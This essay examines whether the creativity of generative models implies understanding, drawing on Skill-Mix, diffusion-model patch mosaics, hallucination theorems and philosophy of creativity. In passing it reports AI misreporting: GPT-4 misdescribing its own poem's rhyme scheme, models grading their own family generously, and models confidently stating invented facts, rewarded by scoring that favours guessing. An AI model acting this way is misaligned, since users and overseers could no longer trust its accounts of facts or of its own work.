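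Whether the successes were genuine depends on how the answers were marked. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* reports that Arora defended letting GPT-4 mark its own work because it has no memory of having written the answers. It therefore can't recognize them as its own, but it could still favor the kind of answer it tends to write. Yu and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to models from their own family, a bias that was strong in Meta's LLaMA-2 and weaker in the GPT models. They also had five researchers mark five GPT-4 answers. The researchers disagreed with one another about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with their average, but they were stricter about whether an answer made sense. The machine graders awarded the mark for making sense more than 90% of the time.

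A check by Zhao and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. They had Claude 3 Opus, which is made by a different company from GPT-4, mark answers by a small model trained on GPT-4's texts. Claude was more generous than GPT-4 and agreed with most of GPT-4's full marks. On tasks with three skills, GPT-4 passed 33% of the answers, and 29% passed with both graders.

GPT-4's low success rate is a much weaker objection. A few successes are enough to show that new combinations are possible, and the failures were often near misses. In the strictest version with five skills, GPT-4's best answers showed about four of the five on average. The task is also hard for people. The researchers needed more than seven minutes per answer when they tried it with four skills. But 12% with three attempts is a poor rate for anyone who wants to rely on the model, and a single attempt would have succeeded less often.

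### From new combinations to understanding

Several prominent researchers took the result as a sign of more than copying. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that it showed GPT-4 to be "much more than a mere stochastic parrot". Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, called combining building blocks in new ways "the essence of creativity". Arora, however, said that the work supported the case for originality but did not address accuracy. Writing a duellist's boast doesn't require getting facts right, so a model's success at it gives little reason to trust that model with a legal brief.

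How much the result damages the stochastic-parrot view depends on how that view is defined. Yu and colleagues defined going beyond a parrot as correctly using combinations of skills and topics absent from the training text. But Bender, Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, had described a system "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". A parrot in this sense may produce combinations that nobody has written before, because old pieces can easily be stitched into a new whole. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes the definition in full and argues that nobody ever made the term clear. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls it an "increasingly contested analogy" and notes that Bender and her co-author Mitchell both published updates on it in 2026.

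Skill-Mix is strong evidence against the word "haphazardly". Given the paper's frequencies, fewer than one in a billion random passages would show five requested skills. GPT-4's solved tasks imply that at least 4% of its attempts succeeded. No plausible amount of clustering explains that difference, so something in the model was selecting words to meet the request.

A system could go beyond copying without understanding what it writes. It might have learned a recipe for each device that works with almost any topic. For self-serving bias, the recipe might be to credit the speaker with success and blame circumstances for failure. The system would then succeed on new combinations without grasping what a duel is or why people make excuses. Success is evidence of understanding only to the extent that a system that understands is more likely to succeed than one that follows such recipes, and Skill-Mix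 doesn't measure how often a system following recipes would succeed. The sentence limit does make simple recipes less likely to work, because with five skills and four sentences, at least one sentence must serve two purposes and still make sense.

Some failures look like misapplied recipes. Yu and colleagues give an example modelled on GPT-4's output for a task about sewing that required modus ponens. The answer begins with "if needles were the keys to crafting melodies" and says what would follow, but it never asserts that needles are such keys, so it has the form of an argument without making an inference. GPT-4 also sometimes mentioned a device instead of using it, as when it compared a second sword to "a red herring in a debate". When skills it mentioned by name earned no credit, GPT-4 lost a third of its successes at combining five skills. A model's explanation of a passage can reveal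 more than the passage itself. LLaMA-2's largest chat model wrote about somebody who calms down before unpicking a seam, then explained that the effect of frustration on sewing illustrated everyday physics.

The 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues makes a high score harder to interpret. They trained two small models on 13,957 short texts written by GPT-4, each showing one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. They then tested the models on combinations of other kinds of skill, such as logic and reasoning about other minds, which had appeared only one at a time in the training texts. On tasks with three of these skills, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's success rate rose from 4% to 37%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 8% to 49%. When LLaMA-2 was trained only on texts showing single skills, it got much better at using them one at a time but succeeded on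 just 5% of the tasks with three.

So combining skills is an ability of its own, and it carries over to skills that the model has never combined. This is further evidence that models don't memorise each combination separately. A few thousand examples can also raise the score enormously, but they are unlikely to have taught the models much about logic or other minds, and may only have drawn out knowledge that was already there. The score is therefore a poor measure of understanding. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) found something similar in a three-billion-parameter Llama model that was weak at modus ponens and statistical syllogism. After learning a special token for each skill separately, the model could use the two skills together with high accuracy.

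Bender declined to comment on Skill-Mix for Quanta Magazine, citing lack of time, but debated Bubeck on the wider question in March 2025. According to Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that a chatbot's words make sense only because readers make sense of them, and that its answers test how closely it models its training data. New combinations don't refute this, because a close enough model of how people write would capture how the devices they use fit together, including in cases nobody has written down. Whether such a model could amount to understanding is still disputed. Bender denies that it could, and Bender and Alexander Koller have argued that a system can't learn meaning from the form of words alone. Bender also insisted that the data needed to test such claims must not be hidden, which is a fair criticism of a calculation about GPT-4 that had to use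 the kind of training data another model was trained on.

Bubeck said in the debate that benchmarks don't show understanding, and that one can judge it only by probing a system in conversation. His answer was "both parrot and spark", and he described understanding as a matter of degree.

Nobody seems to have published Skill-Mix scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Reusing the original test would be a mistake because its full lists of skills and topics are now public, along with many sample answers, and newer models may have trained on them. There is now more direct evidence on the narrow question of copying. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and there was no earlier disproof for it to copy.

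## Can a process without understanding produce new and sensible outputs?

Skill-Mix could not show how often a system without understanding would succeed. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) gives a fairly direct answer for one kind of image generator. A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly would never produce anything new, yet trained models do. To explain this, Kamb and Ganguli wrote down a formula that makes new pictures by comparing and blending small pieces of old ones, then showed that trained networks produce nearly the same pictures.

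### Why perfect training would yield only copies

Each time a diffusion model removes some noise, it needs a direction in which to change every pixel. The ideal direction is the score, along which the probability of the noisy picture rises fastest, and for a finite training set one can write it out exactly. Let $x$ be the current noisy picture, $y$ a picture in the training set $D$, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture at step $t$. Then

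$$s_t(x)=\frac{1}{b_t^{2}}\sum_{y\in D}\left(a_t\,y-x\right)W_t(y\mid x),$$

where $W_t(y\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ is a noisy version of $y$ and not of some other training picture. In words, every training picture pulls the current picture towards itself, and it pulls harder the more likely it is to be the one under the noise.

The weights become more unequal as the noise falls, because $W_t(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x-a_t y\rVert^2/2b_t^2)$. Suppose there are two training pictures, and the squared distance to one is 2 less than to the other. The nearer picture has about 2.7 times the weight of the other when $b_t^2$ is 1, and about 22,000 times when $b_t^2$ is 0.1. Moving towards a picture also raises its weight, so a small early difference grows until one picture has nearly all the weight, and the process ends on an exact copy of it. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers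 Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025) quotes the physicist Giulio Biroli on such models: "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize."

Anything new in the output must therefore come from the network's failure to learn the ideal score. Most such failures would produce nonsense, so a theory has to explain why this one produces recognizable images of shirts and faces.

### Mosaics of patches

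Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole picture. This makes the networks local, meaning that the change to a pixel depends only on the pixels near it. It also makes them translation equivariant, meaning that if the input shifts a few pixels to the left, the output shifts with it, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it lies.

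They then worked out the best approximation to the ideal score possible for a system with these two limits. The formula has the same form as before, but uses patches instead of whole pictures. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch with every patch of that size in the training set, taken from any position in any picture. It then pulls the pixel towards the central pixels of those patches, weighting each by the probability that its patch is the one under the noise. The formula can be computed directly from the training pictures, without any training.

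With equivariance alone, such a system could only return training pictures shifted sideways or up and down. With locality alone, it could combine the sky of one picture with the grass of another, but each piece would have to stay where it was. With both, any piece can go anywhere, provided it fits its neighbours. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process settles, every pixel in the finished picture has exactly the colour of the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

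Their smallest example has a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. The ideal score can return only those two. The local formula, with patches of 3 by 3 pixels, can return any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. (Opposite edges join up, so every pixel has eight neighbours.) Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition, because at least six of the nine pixels in each patch match the central one. On a grid 32 pixels wide, colouring each of the sixteen pairs of columns black or white gives $2^{16}=65{,}536$ such pictures, and stripes are only one of the possible patterns. All but two of these pictures contain borders between black and white, which neither training picture has.

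### How closely trained networks follow the formula

To test whether networks make new pictures the way the formula does, Kamb and Ganguli trained two common types of convolutional network on four collections of images: handwritten digits, items of clothing, small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10), and faces. They gave the network and the formula the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. They had to fit only the patch size, which shrank during the process because the networks use large regions early and small ones late.

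The measure of agreement was $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction. The median was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best network on each collection, but nearer 0.90 for some other pairings of network and collection. This is a demanding test because the formula had to predict which new picture a network would make from a given patch of noise, not just produce pictures in the same style.

The formula also predicted the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula drew them too when given the same noise. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels across, so a patch on the edge of a trouser leg can match the training patches perfectly however many other legs there are. Distant parts of the picture become legs without any information about one another. Kamb told Quanta Magazine that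 the extra fingers in early AI images had reminded him of embryos, whose cells respond to their neighbours without a plan of the whole body.

U4 is therefore false for these networks. The well-formed shirts are very weak evidence that the network understands what a shirt is, because a formula that keeps no count of sleeves makes nearly the same shirts. Sleeve counts are much better evidence, because a system that understood how the parts of a shirt connect would rarely produce the wrong number of sleeves.

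But the theory covers only a small part of what image generators do. The networks were small, and the pictures had about a thousand pixels. Most generators in wide use also have attention, which lets every part of the picture influence every other part. Kamb and Ganguli tried their formula, unchanged, on a publicly available network with attention trained on CIFAR10. Over 100 pictures, the median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal score, which only copies. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to turn the formula's incoherent mosaic into a recognisable object, keeping much of the layout and smoothing the background. How attention does this is unexplained. The theory applies even less to the first DALL-E, which drew the avocado armchairs, because it generated pictures token by token.

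### Where the good sense comes from

Locality explains the novelty of the outputs better than their quality. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, found that small changes to a popular network design led to very different kinds of new picture, many of them highly unrealistic. They conclude that diffusion models succeed only when the network's built-in tendencies closely match the real distribution of pictures. Convolution suits photographs because fur, brick and sky look much the same wherever they appear. A patch mosaic is therefore sensible partly because engineers chose and kept a design that worked, and partly because it reuses patches from photographers' pictures.

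Large generators also need more than local patches at one stage of the process. A zebra with stripes on its neck should also have them on its hindquarters, but a local patch at one end gives no information about the other. In *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define one period in which nearby pixels are not enough to remove the noise correctly, and another in which the picture's category, such as cat or dog, becomes fixed. They prove that the first period falls within the second if the category accounts for part of the correlation between distant regions. Experiments they cite on two larger models, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3, had already found that the periods nearly coincide.

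Liu and colleagues found that giving Stable Diffusion 3 a description narrowed the average gap between its predictions with and without distant context. This fits the idea that the category coordinates the parts of an image. When a user types "zebra", the word already helps keep both ends of the animal consistent. It also means that a large generator does more than combine patches, since something in it has to determine what the whole picture shows. Whether that involves any understanding of zebras is a separate question, and the mathematics of Liu and colleagues does not depend on the answer.

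### Does the account carry over to text?

Part of this explanation also applies to language models. A language model that fitted its training text perfectly would recite it. Apart from duplicates, almost any stretch of a few dozen words occurs only once in the training data, so the best prediction for that data puts all the probability on the word that came next. Real models do not fit their training text this closely, and they produce many new sentences. Locality and equivariance can't explain those sentences, because language models do not have those limits. Biroli called the patch theory "a very important part of the story" but "not the whole story".

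Discrete diffusion, which some language models use, is the closest link between the two. It starts from scrambled or hidden tokens and restores them over several steps. In *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026) derived a version of the patch formula for tokens. It weights each training patch by $e^{-\beta_t d}$, where $d$ is the number of tokens in which the patch differs from the current one and $\beta_t$ grows as the noise disappears. Without the limits of locality and equivariance, the perfect solution again memorises. In their simulations of this solution, more than 98.8% of the tokens in every run matched the closest training example.

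Bechara and colleagues tested the formula on images with their colours reduced to a few values. With eight values and 3 by 3 patches, the trained network and the formula agreed on the most likely token 92% of the time on CIFAR10. With 7 by 7 patches, agreement fell to 82%, because larger patches have so many possible versions that the training data contain few close matches. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens instead of eight, and it usually has attention, which Bechara and colleagues leave to future work. The formula should therefore not be expected to predict a language model's sentences.

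### Why a calibrated model invents facts

For text, the most informative results come from studying only the statistics, without considering how the model works internally. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) asked what follows if a model is merely a good predictor. In this field, hallucinating means producing a plausible falsehood.

Kalai and Vempala's argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. The argument also requires the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the claims it gives a certain probability appear in real text with that probability on average. The first stage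 of training pushes a model towards calibration, since a systematic mismatch would make its predictions worse.

If a model's training data contains a million posts about people's lunches, and 400,000 of them report a lunch that no other post mentions, then about 40% of future posts should report lunches missing from the data. This follows from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, which takes the share of observations seen exactly once as the chance that the next observation will be new. A calibrated model therefore gives at least about 40% of its probability to unseen lunches, but it cannot distinguish those that took place from those that didn't. If there are a million true lunch reports and a trillion equally plausible false ones, nearly all the unseen lunches it generates will be false.

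In its simplest version, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability over the training data,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\geq\;\text{share seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\times\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents. For a perfectly calibrated model and the invented lunches, the right-hand side is $0.40-0-0.0003-0.007$, or about 39%. Kalai and Vempala also describe a crude model that comes close to this limit. It recites known facts most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen claim at random, at the rate that Turing's estimate gives.

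The theorem assumes that training documents are error-free and contain at most one fact each, and that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true. Real text breaks these assumptions, sometimes in ways that could help the model. For instance, if someone eats the same lunch every day, their lunch on any given day is predictable. The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors on systematic facts such as $17<252{,}395$, which follow from rules that a model can learn.

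It also does not make invented citations inevitable, although those are perhaps the best-known hallucinations. A published article usually appears in many places, such as indexes and its author's CV, so few articles should occur only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent citations because they lack the capacity to store so many titles accurately.

An invented fact is weak evidence against understanding, too. Kalai and Vempala point out that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy. Even if the model in the lunch example had complete knowledge of sandwiches, restaurants and people, 40% of its posts would still have to describe lunches it had no record of.

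### Why training does not remove the inventions

The theorem applies to models after the first stage of training, and developers could in principle remove the inventions with later training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know". In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The model is now old, but their explanation does not depend on any particular model.

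They extend the lunch argument to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also relate a model's errors in generating statements to its errors in judging them. Any language model can judge statements by accepting those to which it gives a probability above some threshold. Roughly, its error rate when generating is at least twice its error rate when judging a test set of half true statements and half random false ones. Where the data contain no pattern that separates true from false, the model judges badly and so must generate badly.

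Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after the later stages of training partly because of the tests that developers try to do well on. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

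They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A guess with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.5-4.5=-4$, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. The change would discourage guessing without discouraging new answers that the model has good grounds for.

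### Is hallucination a form of creativity?

Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. The invented title is plausible for the field and the author, but it was the wrong answer to the question. It would have been a good answer if the researchers had asked for a believable title for a dissertation on machine learning.

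Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has defended hallucinations as a by-product of the creativity that makes the models valuable. Bown reports and rejects this defence in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*.

Part of what Altman said has mathematical support. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, work in Kalai and Vempala's framework and call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. If the training data are true, a model that never innovates cannot hallucinate. Das and Srivastava prove that an innovative model almost certainly hallucinates, and that when true statements are rare, nearly all the probability it gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. More training data do not remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. In a small test, they trained very simple word-sequence models on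 2,350 customer reviews. The share of outputs that were new closely tracked the share that did not read like reviews.

But the proof assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for facts like what a stranger ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala compare inventing a book title with writing down an inequality such as $17<124{,}398$. Both may be new, but the inequality is true and anyone can check it. A pocket calculator can produce new, true statements without understanding them and without hallucinating. Das and Srivastava themselves suggest that feedback about truth may let a model hallucinate less while it continues to innovate.

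Bown's objection draws on the psychology of creativity, in which creative work is a search that needs both a way of generating ideas and a way of evaluating them. People who are brainstorming postpone judgement on purpose, but they do judge their ideas eventually, and they don't mistake them for facts in the meantime. Bown therefore sees GPT-4 as a powerful generator that still needs a person to evaluate its ideas. In one of Bown's examples, GPT-4 was asked to complete the title of a 2004 paper that began "Development and the". It added "Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?", the second half of which is the title of a different paper. The result is a rather good suggestion for a new title, but a scholar who put it in a bibliography would be citing a paper that does not exist.

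So the defence works for fiction, brainstorming and anything else that somebody will check before relying on it, but not for a model that presents an invention as a fact. Creativity does not require that, because the model could offer the same title as a suggestion or reply that it cannot supply the real one. Outputs also need checking when no fact is in dispute. Bown describes a supermarket app that made up recipes from the items in customers' baskets. It recommended an "aromatic water mix" as a refreshing drink, but the recipe would have produced chlorine gas.

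## Does being creative imply understanding?

Creative people generally understand their subject, but whether calling a generative model creative implies that it understands depends on what "creative" means. Most psychologists use the "standard definition", which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in 2012. It says that something is creative if it is original and effective, where "effective" also covers useful, appropriate and valuable. Requiring effectiveness excludes what Kant called "original nonsense". Paul and Stokes note in *Attributing Creativity* that the definition suits experiments well, since a psychologist can judge novelty by comparing a participant's work with what they did before, and value by whether it succeeds at a set task.

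On this definition, calling an output "creative" adds nothing to the argument for understanding, because "original" is premise U1 and "effective" is premise U2. Someone who calls the avocado armchair creative has asserted two of the five premises, but still has to show that a system without understanding would have been unlikely to draw it.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden, who distinguished ideas new to their maker from ideas new in history, adds surprise as a third condition for creativity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), she is mainly interested in how a maker produces the surprise, and she links three kinds of surprise to three kinds of process.

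Combinational creativity puts old ideas together in a new way, such as adding wings to a horse to make Pegasus. Exploratory creativity finds a possibility nobody has used within what Boden calls a conceptual space, a set of basic elements and the rules for arranging them. For example, English grammar lets a writer put any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens put seven before "sinner" when he described Scrooge. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as when Schoenberg stopped returning to the starting key at the end of his pieces and Lobachevsky developed a geometry without Euclid's fifth axiom.

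The avocado armchair and the Skill-Mix texts are both combinations. Combining does not require understanding, since a simple program could pair random fruits with random furniture. Transformation does not require it either, since crossing out an axiom is just as easy. The hard part was choosing an axiom whose removal leaves something worth studying, and then working out what that is. So the type of creativity probably matters less than whether the system can tell good results from bad ones.

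In *A Process-centric Analysis of Modern Generative AI As Computational Creativity*, Ventura doubts that generative models can break the rules of their own conceptual space. Their outputs must consist of items from a learned vocabulary in a fixed structure, and Ventura argues that a new concept would need new training data. This seems too strict for language models, whose tokens can spell out any sentence, including an axiom that nobody has considered, just as Lobachevsky used the ordinary alphabet to write down a new axiom.

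### Can a machine originate anything?

In the 1840s the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what "we know how to order it to perform", so any originality would belong to the people giving the orders. Alan Turing thought that computers can surprise us, particularly when we do not immediately see what follows from a given state of affairs. Mark Graham, Callum Cant and James Muldoon recount the disagreement in a book extract on Literary Hub.

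Turing was right that machines can surprise people, but the surprise may only reflect what the person didn't know. For example, almost no one who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on a calculator knows the answer beforehand.

A better reply to Lovelace is that nobody writes a neural network's behaviour as a list of instructions. Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, grants that when a computer does follow a list of if-then instructions, the credit belongs to whoever wrote the list, since that person must already have had the interesting outputs in mind. One example in the Literary Hub extract is AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind that started with only the rules, played itself millions of times and found moves no person had ever played. Its developers cannot have ordered those moves. This answers Lovelace's point about credit, but it leaves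 open whether AlphaZero understands chess.

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) turned Lovelace's doubt into a test. They thought the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell it from a person, had encouraged trickery. One chatbot, Eugene Goostman, posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English. Roughly, a system passes the Lovelace test when its human designer cannot explain how it produced an output.

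The Literary Hub extract contains two objections to the test. Worthless outputs can pass, since chatbots already produce nonsense that their programmers cannot explain. The test may also be too strict, because developers with enough time should be able to explain what their program did. The small image networks of the previous section show that a program's result can change even when the program does not. They passed the test until Kamb and Ganguli published their patch formula, because nobody could say why such a network had drawn a particular pair of three-legged trousers. They fail it now because anyone with the formula, the training pictures and the starting noise can predict the picture quite closely.

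Mark Riedl, who later said that DALL-E "understands vegetables", developed Lovelace 2.0, a new version of the Lovelace test. According to New Scientist's *How Creative Is Your Computer?* (2014), Riedl thought the Turing test was too easy and wanted creativity to be the benchmark of humanlike intelligence. Creativity would be a sensible benchmark if it required much of what people mean by intelligence, but whether it does is the point in dispute.

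### Spilled paint, agency and praise

The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines somebody knocking over paints in a studio, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful, original painting. The painting meets the standard definition of creativity, but Gaut concludes that this was not creativity because the person was merely lucky, so the way a thing came about must matter too.

Gaut thinks the missing element is "flair". A maker with flair acts on purpose, understands the domain, uses judgement in applying its rules, and evaluates the work along the way. If Gaut is right, being creative implies understanding, because creativity requires flair and flair requires understanding. Helliwell disputes the understanding requirement in *Can AI create with flair*. She argues that skill does not imply understanding, and considers whether there could be flair without an agent.

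Paul and Stokes defend a less demanding condition, that the process must depend on somebody's intentional agency. They observe that a person who has to justify calling a Jackson Pollock painting creative will probably talk about how Pollock dripped and threw the paint. "That sunset is creative" sounds like nonsense to them, and so does the claim that Picasso's *Guernica* is creative but nobody is responsible for it. They explain this by arguing that "creative" is a term of praise, and that only those responsible for what they do deserve praise. They also imagine a world whose inhabitants make useful and beautiful things by pure instinct, as easily as we breathe, and judge that it would contain no creativity. They acknowledge that none of these arguments is conclusive alone. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, Stokes and Paul apply the view to AI art and think people are understandably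 reluctant to call it creative.

The spilled paint example supports only the weaker conclusion that creativity excludes accidents, and something can be non-accidental without anyone having intended it. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, gives the example of houseplants, which grow towards a window neither accidentally nor intentionally. To show that creativity also requires an agent, one needs cases such as Gaut's tree, which has an elegant canopy but which Gaut says is not creative. Theorists disagree about such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two, Rudolf Arnheim and Boden herself, who are willing to attribute creativity to natural phenomena such as trees and evolution.

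The world of instinctive makers doesn't settle the question either. If somebody wrote one original and excellent novel after another as easily as breathing, many readers would call that person exceptionally creative. A word can also express approval without assigning credit, as when people call a wine superb.

### Curiosity

Brainard accepts the agency condition and adds curiosity, a motivation to gain something like knowledge or understanding. In Brainard's example, two carpenters build beautiful doll's houses. One follows an elaborate plan from a library book and only wants to complete the commission. The other starts with a vague idea and wants to see what she can make of it. Brainard counts only the second as creative, because she was curious. Trees and evolution have no such motivation. Brainard argues that ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 also lacked it in 2023, because they pursued nothing unless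 a person told them to.

Part of this case is out of date. Brainard drew on a report that GPT-4 lacked an "inner dialogue" for storing and criticising steps of reasoning, but today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps and often revise them. Models that work as agents also look up information nobody told them to find, though usually for a task someone set. Brainard could still reply that the model doesn't care what it finds.

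The condition may be too strict for people as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Paul MacCready took up human-powered flight because he needed the prize money to pay his debts. If wanting a solution for money counts as curiosity, a program that searches for solutions comes fairly close to being curious. If it doesn't, the condition implies that MacCready's aircraft was not a creative achievement, which is hard to believe.

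### What process do the models have?

Ventura examines the creative process itself by comparing generative models with four theories of how a creative computer system should work, and finds much the same gaps each time. The models have no separate step that evaluates finished pieces and discards bad ones. They also do not invent their own aesthetic standards or perceive what they have made. One of the theories is a seven-level scale from random generation to "creation". Ventura places current models at the fourth level, where a system generalises from its examples, and sees a case for the fifth, where it also filters its results.

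This describes a model that writes or draws once and stops, but many working systems also evaluate their output. OpenAI ranked DALL-E's images with CLIP and discarded most of them, and GPT-4 shortened its duelling speech when told to check it. The missing evaluation is therefore easy to add, at least in a crude form. However, a separate scoring program can do it, so having this step does not establish understanding either.

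### Creativity as tuning, and as an ability

When you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise. This is no accident, even though the guitar has no intentions. Langland-Hassan thinks training tunes a neural network in a similar way, and genes and experience have tuned the songwriter Neil Young. Either can then produce works that nobody intended but that aren't flukes. Songwriters' reports give this idea some support. Young says he stops as soon as he notices himself thinking, and Paul Simon says he tries not to think about what a song should say.

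Such reports suggest that finding an idea need not be deliberate. They don't show that a song can be written without deliberation, since Young sits down to write and decides when to stop. Tuning also seems too weak a requirement for creativity. A guitar has it, but nobody calls the guitar creative, and a houseplant's growth towards the light follows just as surely from how the plant works.

Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, start from tuning but object that a single output cannot reveal it. A machine that produced one good painting and then broke down might just have been lucky, while one that kept producing the same painting would be tuned but not creative. They define creativity as the ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and in a goal-directed way. The system's organisation must give it this ability, so that luck does not explain what it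 produces.

On this view, intentions are evidence of the ability but aren't required. Other evidence includes succeeding repeatedly, being designed for the purpose, adapting when something goes wrong, and being able to explain the work afterwards. Emily Brontë wrote only one novel, but she planned it carefully and it contains many smaller creative feats, so it is reasonable to think she could have written another. Langland-Hassan had GPT-4 write a poem and then explain its choices. GPT-4 claimed to have chosen an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymes AABB.

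Pearson and colleagues think that a definition should fit how people use the word, but their evidence of that use is thin. They counted the phrase "creative AI" in books and news up to 2022 and found a sharp recent rise. They concede that some of those writers may have been denying that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI for creative work, just as a brush, Brainard notes, is one of a painter's creative tools. Their stronger evidence is that some theorists call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has intentions, so those theorists can't simply be mistaking software for a person.

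Pearson and colleagues' requirement that the process be goal-directed is more problematic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a snowboarder whose tracks, seen from high above, happen to form a pleasing pattern. Suppose they formed a different, pleasing pattern on every run. The snowboarder would repeatedly produce new and valuable things, and luck would no longer explain it. Pearson and colleagues can still deny that this is creativity because the patterns were never the goal, but then it is unclear whether generative models qualify. As Ventura points out, the models' training objective penalises departures from the training data, and the small image networks made new pictures only because they fell short of that objective. Later training on human preferences or checked answers brings the goal closer to producing something valuable, though not necessarily something new.

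If the requirement is loose enough for those networks to meet, the patch formula should meet it too, since it can turn noise into any number of new, mostly well-formed shirts. Pearson and colleagues might accept that a formula can be creative, but anyone who accepts this can no longer treat creativity as a sign of understanding.

The accounts sort the main cases differently. An asterisk marks entries that extend an account to a case its defenders may not have considered.

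| What creativity requires | Spilled paint | A tree's canopy | Evolution | Generative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality and effectiveness | Creative | Creative | Creative | Creative |
| Intentional agency as well | Not creative | Not creative | Not creative | Not creative, unless they are agents |
| Agency and curiosity as well | Not creative | Not creative | Not creative | Not creative (models of 2023) |
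| Tuning | Not creative | Creative* | Creative* | Creative |
| A repeatable ability | Not creative | Doubtful* | Creative, but less clearly than people | Creative, but less clearly than people |

### Why the inference fails on either definition

The inference from creativity to understanding has two premises:

1. The model's output is creative.
2. Whatever produces creative outputs understands what it is doing.

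On the standard definition of creativity, one can establish the first premise, that the model is creative, by comparing its output with others and judging its quality. But the second premise, that being creative implies understanding, is then false. Evolution produced eyes and wings, which were new and effective when they first appeared, without understanding anything. On Gaut's definition the second premise is true, because creativity requires flair, which includes understanding. But then the output alone can't establish the first premise, because one would have to know already that the model understood, which is what the argument was meant to show.

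The inference looks sound only if one changes the meaning of "creative" partway through. A viewer calls the armchair creative because of how it looks, then reasons as if the word also described how it came about. The change is easy to miss if Paul and Stokes are right that people who call a product creative are implicitly judging the process too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a striking arrangement of stones on a beach. Someone who learned that wind and waves had moved the stones would have to stop calling the arrangement creative, although it would look the same. Calling it creative assumed something about how it came about, so the label could not also be evidence for that assumption.

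People regularly infer processes from products, often with good reason. The strength of such an inference depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the product is if the supposed process made it than if another process did. Calling the product "creative" does not change that ratio.

Some accounts of creativity that focus on the process do not mention understanding. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Dean Keith Simonton held that creative work involves blind variation, which ranges from random guesses to loosely guided search, followed by selection of what succeeds. OpenAI's use of CLIP to pick the best of DALL-E's many attempts fits this account fairly well. If Campbell and Simonton are right, DALL-E and CLIP together might be creative, but that would leave open whether they understood anything.

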